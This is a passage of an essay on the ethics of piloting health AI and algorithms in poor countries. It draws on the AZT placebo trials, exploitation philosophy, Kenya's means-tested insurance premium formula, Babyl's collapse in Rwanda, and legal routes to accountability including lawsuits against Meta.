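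Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the two American health agencies behind many of the trials, called the Tuskegee comparison unfair. Their *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997) argues that nobody had proved the long course effective in poor countries, that those countries could not afford it, and that a placebo group would give a definitive answer about safety and effectiveness where the trial took place.

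This last argument is a strong one. Suppose that a trial without a placebo had found HIV in 15% of infants after the short course and 10% after the long one. A health ministry that could never afford the long course would still not know whether to buy the short one. The short course would be well worth buying if 25% of infants would catch HIV without any drug, but nearly useless if only 16% would. Researchers might have estimated the untreated rate from earlier hospital records, but less reliably than from a placebo group.

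In February 1998 a trial in Thailand showed that a short course cut transmission by about half, and sponsors stopped giving placebos in similar trials. Poor countries now had good evidence for a treatment closer to what they could afford. But the value of that evidence does not settle what the researchers owed the women who took the placebo. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* (Landes, 2005) points out that the trials' supporters called the long course unnecessary for the comparison group because women there would not normally get it. They did not claim to be unable to supply it. Varmus and Satcher had the better case about what a ministry needed to know, but this was a weak reason for withholding the drug from women already in the researchers' care.

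Bayer complains that both sides argued about method and neglected the fact that poor countries could not afford an existing treatment. A lower price for the long course would have made much of the dispute unnecessary. Similarly, the best alternative to an AI adviser may be money for more nurses, and comparing two pieces of software will not show that.

### Which standard of care researchers owe

The standard of care is the minimum treatment that researchers owe to everyone in a study. Angell wanted it to be the best proven treatment anywhere in the world, while the trials' sponsors accepted whatever was normal locally. Landes quotes an intermediate position from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, which says that where the universal standard is not appropriate, researchers should provide at least the best treatment available through the country's public health system.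 *Microbicides Development Programme*, a paper on HIV-prevention trials in Tanzania, found no international consensus. But according to *HIV Treatment-as-Prevention Research at a Crossroads*, nobody in the dispute has defended giving people less than they would get locally.

Most AI trials avoid the worst of this problem. Angell accepted placebo groups where there was real doubt about whether a treatment worked, and there is such doubt about most AI advisers. Patients in Nairobi whose clinical officers worked without AI Consult received their usual care and missed nothing proven to be better.

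It is harder to decide which safeguards a developer owes the patients who do get the tool. If a doctor reviews every AI prescription for American patients, the universal standard would require the same for Kenyans. The local standard might require only a nurse, because those patients would otherwise see only a nurse. Nuffield's position would suggest the best supervision the country's public clinics can provide, which in many places means a nurse in the room and a doctor on the phone.

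Angell also suspected a motive close to what Chowdhury now calls innovation arbitrage. She wrote that research in poor countries becomes more attractive as "regulations at home become more restrictive", and that many such studies could not take place in the countries that sponsored them.

### Deals that leave both sides better off

A project can meet all three conditions of arbitrage and still leave people better off than they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) calls such deals mutually beneficial exploitation and discusses the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, but she is worse off than she would be if the seller had asked a fair price. Likewise, in the invented district, 90 people harmed is better than 100 but worse than 74.

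Wertheimer judges fairness by the terms two sides would reach in a competitive market where neither lacks information or faces undue pressure. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that this standard ignores how rich or poor the two sides are apart from the deal, and that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds it too conservative. It is still useful for AI projects, because one can ask what a health ministry would get if several developers were competing for access to its clinics. Utah's terms for Nolla on insurance and data give a rough idea of what a government with some bargaining power can obtain. If a poorer country got much less for a similar test, that would be evidence of unfairness.

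Defenders of such deals often rely on what Wertheimer named the nonworseness claim. This claim holds that if a company has the right to stay out of a country, and people there agree to a deal that benefits them and harms nobody else, making the deal cannot be morally worse than staying out. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used this reasoning to defend sweatshops, because they give poor workers some benefit while firms that stay out of their country give them none. An AI developer could similarly argue that it should not get more blame for offering an imperfect health adviser in Kenya than its competitors get for doing nothing there.

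Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most specialists doubt it. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that the critics never denied the benefit, and that pointing to it does not answer their complaint about unfairness. He draws a comparison with consent, arguing that few people would think it acceptable to force someone into a deal merely because the person gained from it, so benefit is not all that matters.

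AI pilots may also fail to meet the claim's own requirements. In the invented example, the ten healthy people who get the wrong treatment are worse off than they would be without the tool. A defender could answer that, judged before the release, the tool lowered every patient's risk from 10% to 9%, so everyone could expect to benefit. This is fair if the risk falls evenly and patients agreed to it. A foreign company may be free to stay away, but a health ministry has a duty to its own citizens and cannot excuse a bad project by saying that it could have done nothing.

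The nonworseness claim, that exploiting people is no worse than neglecting them, can also count against people who stay away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if the claim is true, neglect may be worse than most of us think. A company that avoids poor countries for fear of criticism protects its reputation, but it doesn't help any patients there.

Outsiders may have good reason not to block a deal even if it is wrong. Faraci imagines an employer who pays less than a worker needs to live on but could afford to pay more. The job is still the worker's best option. Faraci argues that the employer acts wrongly, but that outsiders should not do anything that would make the employer withdraw the job. This objection does not apply if the employer would still offer the job on better terms. A rule against charging $1,000 for water helps the hiker if the seller would still sell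 it for $5, but she may die if the seller would leave instead.

For AI, then, much depends on whether the developer would stay if it had to evaluate its system locally. The hypothetical diagnostic company in the earlier calculation would have paid for a cheap evaluation but left if it had been expensive. A funder can get some evidence of what developers would do by making evaluation a condition of the grant and seeing who still applies.

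### Fair benefits

Another way to prevent exploitation is to give participants enough in return. The usual rule for medical trials was that a successful treatment should become "reasonably available" in the host community. El Setouhy, Agbenyega and colleagues proposed a broader standard in *Fair benefits for research in developing countries* (2002). Many of the 30 authors worked at African institutions. According to Mantell, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, they objected that the rule covers only one kind of benefit and gives people nothing if the trial fails. They wanted the community to decide whether the whole package of benefits, including health training, better facilities and jobs, was fair.

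The proposal suits AI pilots well because many of them fail. A district that tests a chatbot for a year and then rejects it could keep the internet connection, the trained staff and a copy of the data. Similarly, the Rwanda Biomedical Centre owns the dataset from the LLM study in Rwanda.

Its weakness is that people in need may accept very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who must sell her phone to the only buyer around after her hotel room is burgled. The price may be rational for both, but it reflects the burglary. A clinic with no money could likewise agree to poor terms because it has no other offer. Communities would bargain better if they could read earlier agreements, as anyone can read Utah's.

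Benefits for the community may also do nothing for the person who was hurt. A new clinic roof doesn't help a patient who took the wrong medicine. Brock's *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) argues that promises about trial participants' future care address exploitation better than promises to make the drug available in the country. Brock also rejects the complaint that offering people a place in research is coercive. A sensible agreement would guarantee treatment and compensation to anyone the tool injures, and let the community choose the other benefits.

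### Access and quality

Chowdhury writes in Compiler that equitable care "does not mean simply providing access where there was none before", and that equity requires assessing quality. Her claim would be hard to defend if she meant that poor patients should get no tool until it is as good as what rich patients have. Where the tested version is not feasible, withholding the tool would leave 100 people harmed instead of 90 for the sake of equality with people elsewhere.

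But she asks for an assessment of quality, and for money to pay for it, which is a much easier demand to defend. Without an assessment nobody knows whether the total is 90 or 105. Nor does anyone know how the harm is divided. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients speak a language the system handles badly:

| | No tool | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| 800 speakers of the main language | 80 harmed (10%) | 62 harmed (7.8%) |
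| 200 speakers of the other language | 20 harmed (10%) | 28 harmed (14%) |
| All 1,000 | 100 harmed | 90 harmed |

The overall result is the same as before. Everyone has gained access to the tool, but it has made the minority, a fifth of the patients, worse off. A developer who reported only the total could call the project a success. The remedy might be as simple as offering the tool only in the main language until the other version improves, but the developer has to measure the two groups separately to see that it's needed.

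### Whether the "testing ground" label denies people's agency

Calling Africa or Asia a testing ground can unfairly cast governments, doctors and scientists there as victims of a foreign plan, with no part in the decision. Time reported that the African researchers behind the AZT trials were looking for a treatment their countries could afford, and had themselves approached American agencies for sponsorship. Varmus and Satcher insisted that such research needs the host country's support and involvement. In the AI projects, Rwanda's technology minister demanded models trained on Rwandan data, and Penda built AI Consult into its own clinics because it wanted the tool.

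Some critics answer that poor countries have little real choice. Landes argues that debt and the reforms international lenders demanded had weakened health services, so those countries were not entirely responsible for their low standard of care. That matters when judging whether a deal is fair. But if it meant that a poor government's decisions never count, foreigners would have to decide for it, which would not be much better.

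A better reply is that a government's consent is not the same as the patient's. A ministry can open its clinics, relax its rules and spend its budget, but its agreement doesn't mean that a mother knows software wrote the advice she is reading, or that she accepts the risk. Ministers may also gain investment and publicity from launching a system, while patients are harmed by its mistakes. Many parents had no say in India's HPV vaccine project, even though two state governments took part.

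The patient's consent has limits too. Angell considered it insufficient because researchers know much more than the people they study and have authority over them. A patient in a clinic with one nurse cannot easily judge a language model's error rate, so somebody independent has to check the tool before anyone asks the patient to agree to it.

Citizens may disagree with their government, and this can also count in favour of early release. Someone who lives a day's walk from the nearest clinic may want an AI adviser that the ministry has refused to allow, and critics abroad who want the pilot stopped do not speak for that person either.

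## Ignored warnings and abandoned services

Releasing a system early depends on someone repairing its faults, but the people who find a fault may have no power to make anyone fix it or switch the system off. This happened with the formula that sets health insurance premiums in Kenya. A system can also disappear when its owner goes bankrupt or its funder leaves and nobody else has a duty to keep it running. Rwanda lost a telephone health service with more than two million users this way.

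### How Kenya estimates what people can pay

In October 2024, Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) took over from the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF). Every household must now register and pay 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. Employers deduct the money from salaries. But about 83% of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips, so the authority has to estimate what their households earn.

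Kenya's algorithm uses proxy means testing, which estimates a household's income from visible facts such as roof material and possessions. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an investigation that the newsrooms Africa Uncensored and Lighthouse Reports, working with The Guardian, published in May 2026. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarises the investigation.

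A household answers dozens of questions about things like its toilet, its walls and whether it owns a radio. The software turns the answers into 43 variables, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to predict how much the household consumes. This prediction stands in for income. The weights differ for rural and urban households. They come from a survey of 17,000 households that recorded both what people owned and what they consumed, which the journalists variously date to 2020 and 2021. The journalists and the Kenyan press call the system AI, although its technique, linear regression, is much older than modern AI.

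Margaret Grosh, a World Bank economist, helped formalise proxy means testing in the 1990s. Governments have mostly used it to decide who is poor enough to receive cash or food, so families wrongly rated as too rich get no help. In Kenya, families wrongly rated this way are billed instead.

### The warnings before the launch

In 2023 Palladium, a consultancy with funding from USAID, advised the health ministry on the early design. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked there, told the journalists that the designers knew the formula would misjudge many households and had to choose which mistakes to make. They could classify the poor correctly and undercharge many richer people, or classify the rich correctly and overcharge many poor people. Khaoya said the government chose the second option.

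The authority later hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the tool. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that published the investigation, quotes IDinsight's 2024 report, which called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey included too many middle-income households and few from the poorest areas, and Kenya had gone through several economic shocks since it was conducted. With no newer national survey available, IDinsight proposed adjustments to the formula and a way for people to contest their premiums. It expected the adjustments to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, but did not guarantee any overall improvement if the system launched immediately. It delivered the new code at the end of September 2024, days before the system went live.

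Unnamed sources described other warnings. One said that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned that the formula would handle irregular earnings poorly. Another described resistance inside the health ministry and said the system "was bulldozed through". An engineer who helped build the model said the government, after seeing early revenue estimates, asked whether the model could be made to yield more.

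The speed of the reform is better documented. Zil Audi-Poquillon interviewed 48 people involved in Kenya's health reforms for *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (allAfrica, 2026). The president's office ran the 2023 reform, cut parliamentary scrutiny from 14 days to three, and got the law passed in six weeks. A similar reform led by the health minister had failed in 2004, so the president may have had reason to think this one would also fail if it moved more slowly.

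Consultants and international bodies could only advise against the launch, but the courts could have stopped it. In July 2024 the High Court struck down parts of the law because the public had been given too little say. An appeal court then suspended that ruling, and the launch went ahead.

### How journalists rebuilt the formula

The government had published the formula in March 2024, but only as mathematical notation, without the list of household facts that went into it. Africa Uncensored requested the details in August 2025. The authority did not answer until Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to. In November it released the list of variables and the type of regression, but not the weights.

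The journalists then worked out their own weights. They obtained the survey from Kenya's statistics bureau and separated rural from urban households. They fitted a regression to 80% of each group and used it to predict the consumption of the remaining 20%. Because the survey recorded what those households consumed, the journalists could check every prediction. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

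The rebuilt model predicted 16% of the poorest households correctly and overestimated 80% of them. It underestimated more than 60% of the wealthiest households. It placed 39% of the poorest 40% of households above that group, and over half of the poorest quarter above that quarter. People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) reported that the tool would overcharge 80–90% of people, but the 80% figure applies only to the poorest households.

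Lighthouse Reports gives an example from the survey of an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. Under the model, they would pay more than two and a half times what they should, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and he completed a year of vocational school.

The journalists also tested IDinsight's adjustments, which first sort households into low, middle and high incomes and then into narrower bands. The share of households placed in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%. This test may be unfair to IDinsight, because the journalists used the old survey, which IDinsight had criticised, and IDinsight had collected its own new data. It is also unclear whether the authority ever adopted the adjustments. It told the journalists in November 2025 that it was using the original method.

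The rebuilt model is not an exact copy. The authority may have cleaned the data or corrected the results in ways it did not disclose, and real applicants may answer differently from survey respondents. The general pattern is probably still right, because any regression of this kind produces it.

### Why the poor pay too much and the rich too little

A formula that knows only about roofs and radios cannot distinguish a poor family with a good roof from a richer one with the same roof. Its best guess for both lies between them. As a result, predictions bunch towards the middle, and the amount of bunching depends on R², the share of the differences between households that the formula explains:

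**Predicted distance from the average ≈ R² × real distance from the average**

In the rebuilt model, R² was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. The distances are on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of income is an equal step. Suppose, for illustration, that an average rural household has an income of 24,000 shillings a month. With an R² of 0.46, typical results would be:

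| Real monthly income (shillings) | Predicted income | Correct premium | Premium charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 12,700 | 300 (the minimum) | 350 |
| 12,000 | 17,400 | 330 | 480 |
| 24,000 | 24,000 | 660 | 660 |
| 48,000 | 33,000 | 1,320 | 910 |
| 96,000 | 45,400 | 2,640 | 1,250 |

The household on 12,000 shillings pays 45% too much, while the one on 96,000 pays less than half of what it owes. The 300-shilling minimum harms the poorest household more than the formula does, because it is 5% of that household's income.

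The authority could protect the poor by lowering every prediction. A cut of about 31% would give the household on 12,000 shillings the correct premium. But the average household would then pay about 450 shillings instead of 660, and the one on 48,000 would pay 620 instead of the 1,320 it owes. The insurance fund would have much less money for treatment, and poor patients need that money too. A more accurate formula would reduce both errors but require better data.

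Khaoya defended the government's choice by arguing that a rich person who pays too little will never report it, whereas a poor person who pays too much can appeal. This argument is reasonable only if appeals work. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, used the automated appeal line and was refused without a reason. Her case alone does not show how most appeals end.

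People may also need treatment before anyone can hear an appeal. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living, broke her leg and learned at the hospital that she had to pay a year's premium of 7,800 shillings, compared with 3,600 at the minimum rate. Her friends raised less than half of what she owed, and the hospital sent her home. She had an operation a week later but has not been able to afford further premiums or aftercare.

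### The authority's reply and what has happened since

The authority did not answer the journalists' questions before publication, but it defended the tool on 6 May 2026. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports the authority's main figure, that 92% of informal-sector households have premiums of 850 shillings a month or less. This shows that most premiums are low in absolute terms, but not that they are correct. A premium of 850 shillings implies an income of about 30,900, so a household that earns 12,000 and pays 650 is among the 92% even though its premium is nearly double what it should be. The authority's figures also imply that over half of these households now pay more than the flat 500 shillings that informal workers paid if they joined the old fund.

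The authority's criticism of the old fund is stronger. It points out in People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) that somebody earning 10,000 shillings paid 500, or 5% of their income, while somebody earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%. Under the new rules, they would owe 300 and 27,500 shillings if the authority knew their real incomes. The authority also calls proxy means testing a globally recognised best practice and says it used outside experts' advice to improve the tool.

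Other ways of identifying the poor also have serious faults, and the journalists did not compare the formula with any of them. Maritim et al. (2026) describe an earlier Kenyan scheme that subsidised insurance for people the labour ministry had identified as poor or vulnerable. About 65% of the beneficiaries came from the wealthiest groups. A later scheme, in which counties largely chose the recipients, also left out people who qualified. Officials and other experts interviewed for the study still worried that proxy means testing would exclude poor people, invite manipulation and miss what communities regard as poverty.

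*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025), a research paper since withdrawn, covered the design of such a tool for Kenya. Its abstract reported that the tool would wrongly exclude only 2.7% of the poorest quarter of households, whereas the journalists' model missed more than half. The paper used a different kind of regression, which is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself. Ng'ang'a and Khaoya wrote it for a United Nations University institute, which withdrew it at their request in May 2026, the month the investigation came out. The withdrawal notice gives no reason.

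The means test was still in use in late November 2026, according to *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'* (2026), an Africa Check guide in allAfrica. President William Ruto had just told parliament that 33.7 million Kenyans were registered. He cited a small-scale farmer who paid 840 shillings a month and had a kidney transplant, for which the scheme paid 966,000 shillings, or about 96 years of her premiums. Her case shows how much the insurance can help people who manage to stay in it.

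Far fewer people pay than register. By March 2026 the scheme had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors. If employers were paying for all 4.2 million salaried members, only about 600,000 informal members, or 5%, were up to date. The share is higher if some employers were not paying. Excessive premiums are probably one reason members do not pay, but healthy people may also delay, and some may doubt that hospitals will honour the insurance.

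Opponents have challenged the health scheme through politics and the courts. In July 2026, Ruto abandoned a means-tested system of university funding, admitting that "it didn't work", and a senator urged him to reconsider the health scheme as well (allAfrica, *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn*, 2026). A petition filed earlier that year asked the High Court to suspend the scheme, challenging the authority's legal power to act as an insurer (Capital FM, *SHA under legal fire as petition questions healthcare financing framework in Kenya*, 2026). Even if the petition succeeds, the court might not examine the formula's errors.

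### Whose decision it was

Kenya's government decided to use this formula. It passed the law, chose which errors to accept and launched the system after its own consultants had warned against relying on it. An American aid agency paid for some of the early advice, but no foreign developer chose Kenya for its weak rules, and there is no sign that any used lessons from Kenya to improve a product at home. Of the three conditions of arbitrage, only the third clearly applies, because Kenyans bear the harm from the mistakes.

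The case is therefore evidence that local ownership alone does not prevent harm. Kenya had a national survey, local economists, an elected parliament and courts, and the government still overrode the warnings. Some institutions did help afterwards, since the journalists could not have rebuilt the formula without the access-to-information law and the Ombudsman. But exposing an error doesn't oblige anyone to correct it, and a stopping rule would have had to be in place before October 2024.

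### Babyl in Rwanda

Babyl was the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health. Patients dialled a short code from any mobile phone to register, book an appointment and consult a doctor, according to Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, an account by people who built the service. This suited Rwanda, where only about 10% of people had smartphones. In March 2020 Babyl signed a ten-year agreement with the government to offer the service nationwide.

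By 2023 Babylon's service was the largest digital health service in Rwanda. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports 2.8 million users at the end of 2022, about a fifth of the population, and 4,000 consultations a day. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* gives 2.4 million users. The two counts may differ in date or method. The Gates Foundation gave the service $2.2 million, less than a dollar per user, so it depended heavily on other money.

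According to the business school INSEAD, Babyl later added AI triage, software that helps judge how urgently a patient needs care, in its call centres and in public health centres. INSEAD credits this with shorter consultations and better care. But patients had been using Babyl mainly to speak to doctors and nurses, so we can learn more from its closure about dependence on a single company than about whether the AI worked.

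In August 2023 a deal to rescue Babylon collapsed. The next day Babylon's largest American customer, which had provided nearly half of its US revenue, cancelled almost all its contracts. The company filed for liquidation in the United States, and Babyl began to wind down for reasons unrelated to how well the service worked in Rwanda.

Babyl's service in Rwanda took some weeks to shut down, although ICTworks, a site about technology in development, writes that a fifth of Rwandans lost it "overnight" because of decisions in London. Babyl at first said it was still operating six days a week, and in September allAfrica reported that the health ministry was negotiating to keep the service going. The talks evidently did not prevent a break. Musange, Gashaija and colleagues, in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, date the halt to September 2023, three and a half years into the ten-year agreement,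 and add that the system was then being redesigned.

Patients could still visit health centres, but they again faced the long trips and queues that the service had spared them. It is unclear what happened to the medical records of more than two million people. Such records may be among the few valuable assets a bankrupt company has left, so the original contract should include an exit clause covering them.

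Rwanda had no control over Babylon's finances, and ICTworks blames foreign ownership for the closure. But a Rwandan company that lost its main source of money could have closed just as suddenly. Patients had no one with both the duty and the means to take over the service, such as a ministry with a copy of the software, access to the records and a budget for the doctors' wages. Rwanda would have had to pay for such a backup while Babyl was running well and seemed not to need it.

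Babyl is weak evidence of arbitrage. Babylon's collapse hurt Rwandans, but it also hurt the company's customers elsewhere. It does not show that Babylon chose Rwanda for lax rules or used Rwandan patients to improve a product for Britain.

### Uganda's halt and the closure of USAID

A government can also step in before it depends on a service. In January 2012 Uganda's health ministry ordered a halt to digital health projects until it had approved them. Donors and charities had started dozens of small schemes, many based on text messages. These schemes often duplicated one another and could not exchange data with the national system. The ministry wanted new projects to fit its own plans and work with its records.

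The halt shows that a poorer country can refuse what donors offer. But it held up useful projects along with wasteful ones, and a ministry with few technical staff can take a long time to approve anything. Prior approval also does not guarantee that a project will last, since Babyl closed even though it had a signed agreement with the government.

In 2025 many health systems suddenly lost a funder. The American government froze most foreign aid in January, and USAID ceased to operate as an independent agency in July. Users lost access to data systems run for PEPFAR, the American HIV programme. American funding ended for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected comparable household data in about 90 countries for four decades. AI projects depend on such data, though these were not AI systems themselves. Without recent surveys, a ministry will find it harder to notice that a formula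 or a model no longer fits its population, which was one of IDinsight's complaints in Kenya.

USAID's closure also removed people who might have answered for earlier projects. By the time journalists published their analysis of Kenya's premium formula, the agency that had funded some of the early advice no longer existed. Aid grants usually end on a fixed date even when the donor still exists, so a health ministry should know from the start who will pay the running costs after that date. If nobody will, a smaller system it can afford may be the better choice.

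### Do 80% of African health AI pilots fail?

Advocates of better planning often claim that about 80% of AI health pilots in Africa never grow into lasting services. Okumu (2026), in *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, attributes the figure to "most credible estimates" from reviews and donor evaluations but names none of them. The figure may be roughly right, but it is not evidence, because without a named study nobody can check which pilots it covers, how long they had to expand or what counts as expansion.

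Okumu's explanation is more useful than the number. He blames design teams without clinicians, unsettled ownership of data after the pilot, and a lack of money for training after launch. He thinks the technology is rarely the reason. His example is less clear-cut. A foreign transcription tool could not follow patients who mixed Swahili with Sheng, a Nairobi slang. He calls that a failure of design, but one could equally call it a failure of the technology.

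Even a reliable failure rate would be hard to interpret, because some pilots should end. Suppose 100 pilots test 40 useful tools and 60 useless ones, and 20 expand. The failure rate is 80% whether those 20 are all useful or all useless. In the first case, the health system has rightly dropped 60 tools and lost 20 good ones, while in the second it has lost every good tool and is paying for bad ones. By the same measure, Kenya's premium formula would count as a success because it went into use nationwide.

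## Who can be held to account: laws, contracts and courts

Kenya's consultants could warn the government about its premium formula but had no power to block it. Whether anybody can force a repair or obtain compensation depends on who was at fault and which rules apply to them. In an invented case, a chatbot tells a nurse in western Kenya the wrong dose of an antibiotic for a child, who loses her hearing. An American company supplied the model, a foundation paid for the project, a charity ran it, and the health ministry approved it for public clinics.

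The family's simplest option is to sue the charity or the clinic for negligence, because both are in Kenya and dealt with the child directly. But they probably have the least money of anyone involved and the least control over the model. Other tools apply to the other parties:

| Who might answer | Tool | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Medical device law | Software meant to diagnose or treat | Device regulator | The developer calls the product general information |
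| Developer or charity | Data protection law | Use of personal data | Data regulator and courts | It covers privacy, not bad advice |
| Developer | Lawsuit | An injury with a link to the country | Courts | Years of argument over jurisdiction |
| Funder | Development bank's complaint body | Harm from a project the bank finances | The body and the bank's board | It cannot order compensation, and foundations rarely have one |
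| Charity or developer | Contract or grant agreement | Breach of a clause | The other party | The patient did not sign it |
| Host government | Constitutional petition | Breach of rights or of the duty to consult | Courts | It may end a project without compensating anyone |

### Host-country law

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 would almost certainly apply to the chatbot, since it covers even foreign companies that handle data about people in Kenya. The organisation in charge must send the Data Protection Commissioner an impact assessment sixty days before high-risk processing begins. Worldcoin failed to do this kind of assessment properly. The Act also gives people rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them.

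None of this would do much to help the child. An assessment can thoroughly examine who reads the messages without checking whether the dose is right. The rule on automated decisions does not apply if a nurse makes the final choice, even if that nurse nearly always follows the chatbot. The commissioner can fine a company at most 5 million shillings (about $38,500) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Even the maximum fine is less than the $100,000 repair that the invented company skipped earlier. People can claim compensation separately.

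Penalties elsewhere in Africa can be much larger. Nigeria's consumer protection regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Lagos court has since ruled against the company as well. The judge held that Meta's contract with its users did not give it a legal basis for profiling them, and gave the company eight weeks to comply. By similar reasoning, a tutoring company might need more than a line in its terms of service to train a model on pupils' questions.

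Medical device law is better suited to a case like the wrong dose, because device regulators ask for evidence that a product is safe and works. It generally applies to software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, so a company can often avoid it by describing a chatbot as general information, or as an aid to a clinician who makes the decision. Since 2016, American law has also exempted some advisory software if clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

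Many smaller regulators save money by relying on American or European approvals. This is sensible for a thermometer but not for software whose accuracy depends on local patients and cameras. It also does not help with products that have never had to seek approval anywhere.

Some countries are trying to fill these gaps with laws on AI itself. In Kenya, Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored an Artificial Intelligence Bill in 2026. Capital FM's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) describes the bill's four levels of risk, partly modelled on the European Union's AI Act, with the heaviest duties on high-risk systems in fields such as health care, finance and public administration. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the bill would have created an AI commissioner who could register and audit systems and investigate complaints.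 The commissioner could have examined the premium formula without waiting for journalists to rebuild it.

The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October, objecting to its fines, prison terms and compliance duties. At the start of December, it was recommending that the Senate not proceed, arguing that a law should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Kenya therefore still has no law specifically on AI.

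Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts systems by risk and covers foreign companies active in the country. Systems already in use have a year to comply, but those in health, education and finance have 18 months. Hospitals and schools may need the extra time, but many AI for Good projects operate there.

### Home-country law and the export gap

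The EU's AI Act applies mainly to systems that companies sell or put into service in Europe, wherever the companies are based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. It would not normally cover a French firm that sold a diagnostic tool only in Kenya. Nor would it normally stop a firm from exporting a system for practices that the Act bans in Europe. Human rights groups asked for a ban on such exports but did not get it.

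The Act may still help people elsewhere. It covers EU organisations that use AI, so a German charity running a high-risk system in Kenya might have duties under it, though how far these extend to work abroad is untested. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must also document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A Kenyan clinic that uses the same model benefits somewhat from that work, but nobody has to check the model's advice in Swahili.

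European data protection law covers personal data that a company handles as part of its European office's activities, even if the people concerned live in Africa. Those people can complain to a European regulator, so it helps a Kenyan with a grievance to find out where the developer has offices.

American rules on exporting medical devices depend heavily on the importing country's law. A company can generally export a lower- or medium-risk device without American approval if the device meets the buyer's specifications, does not break the importing country's law, carries an export label and is not on sale in the United States. For a high-risk device, the company needs either permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or approval from a trusted regulator on a list that includes the EU, Japan and South Africa.

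This arrangement respects other countries' right to decide for themselves, and it works where they have a functioning regulator. But if a country has no rule on diagnostic software, exporting it there does not break local law. Congress also wrote these provisions with physical goods in mind, and it is unclear how they apply when a clinic uses a model on an American server.

American rules that protect research participants apply abroad to studies with federal funding, but generally not to studies funded only by private foundations. As government aid shrinks and foundations pay for more of the work, these rules will cover fewer projects.

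In the invented case, the AI Act does not apply because nobody uses the chatbot's answers in Europe. If the model's maker sells a general assistant, the FDA may have no device to regulate. American and European regulators leave safety in Kenya to the Kenyan authorities, who may be relying on American and European approvals.

Governments have dealt with a similar gap in the trade in dangerous chemicals. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, a country that bans or severely restricts a chemical must notify the importing country before its companies export it. A comparable rule for AI could require developers to tell the host country's regulator whether a product has approval at home and, if not, why. The host country could still accept the product.

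### The Kenyan cases against Meta

If no regulator acts, an injured person has to sue, and a foreign developer is likely to argue that the court has no power over it. Kenyan courts have considered this argument in three cases against Meta. The cases concern Facebook, not AI for Good projects, but one is about harm that people attribute to an algorithm.

In November 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, a group of men shot dead Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, outside his home. Three weeks earlier, Facebook posts had begun accusing him of links to Tigrayan rebels. His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher whom Facebook users had also targeted, and the Katiba Institute, which later won the Worldcoin case, sued with him. They allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts and that Meta failed to remove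 them. They want a victims' compensation fund of $2.4 billion, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*, though other reports give lower figures.

In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta argued before the High Court of Kenya that it was registered in Delaware and had no staff or equipment in Kenya, that Kenya's constitution did not apply to events in Ethiopia, and that nobody could carry out orders about its algorithm in Kenya. It added that users had agreed in its terms of service to take disputes to courts in California. The petitioners replied that a contractor's moderators had reviewed the posts in Nairobi, that Meta sold advertising in Kenya, and that a contract could not settle a claim about fundamental rights.

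On 3 April 2025 the judge refused to throw out the case. He accepted that decisions by moderators in Kenya might affect human rights beyond its borders, and held that the court could hear such a claim. He did not find Meta at fault, and he sent the case to a bench of at least three judges. The questions for them include the court's power over digital decisions with effects in other countries, so Meta could raise part of its argument again. Its lawyers also asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025).

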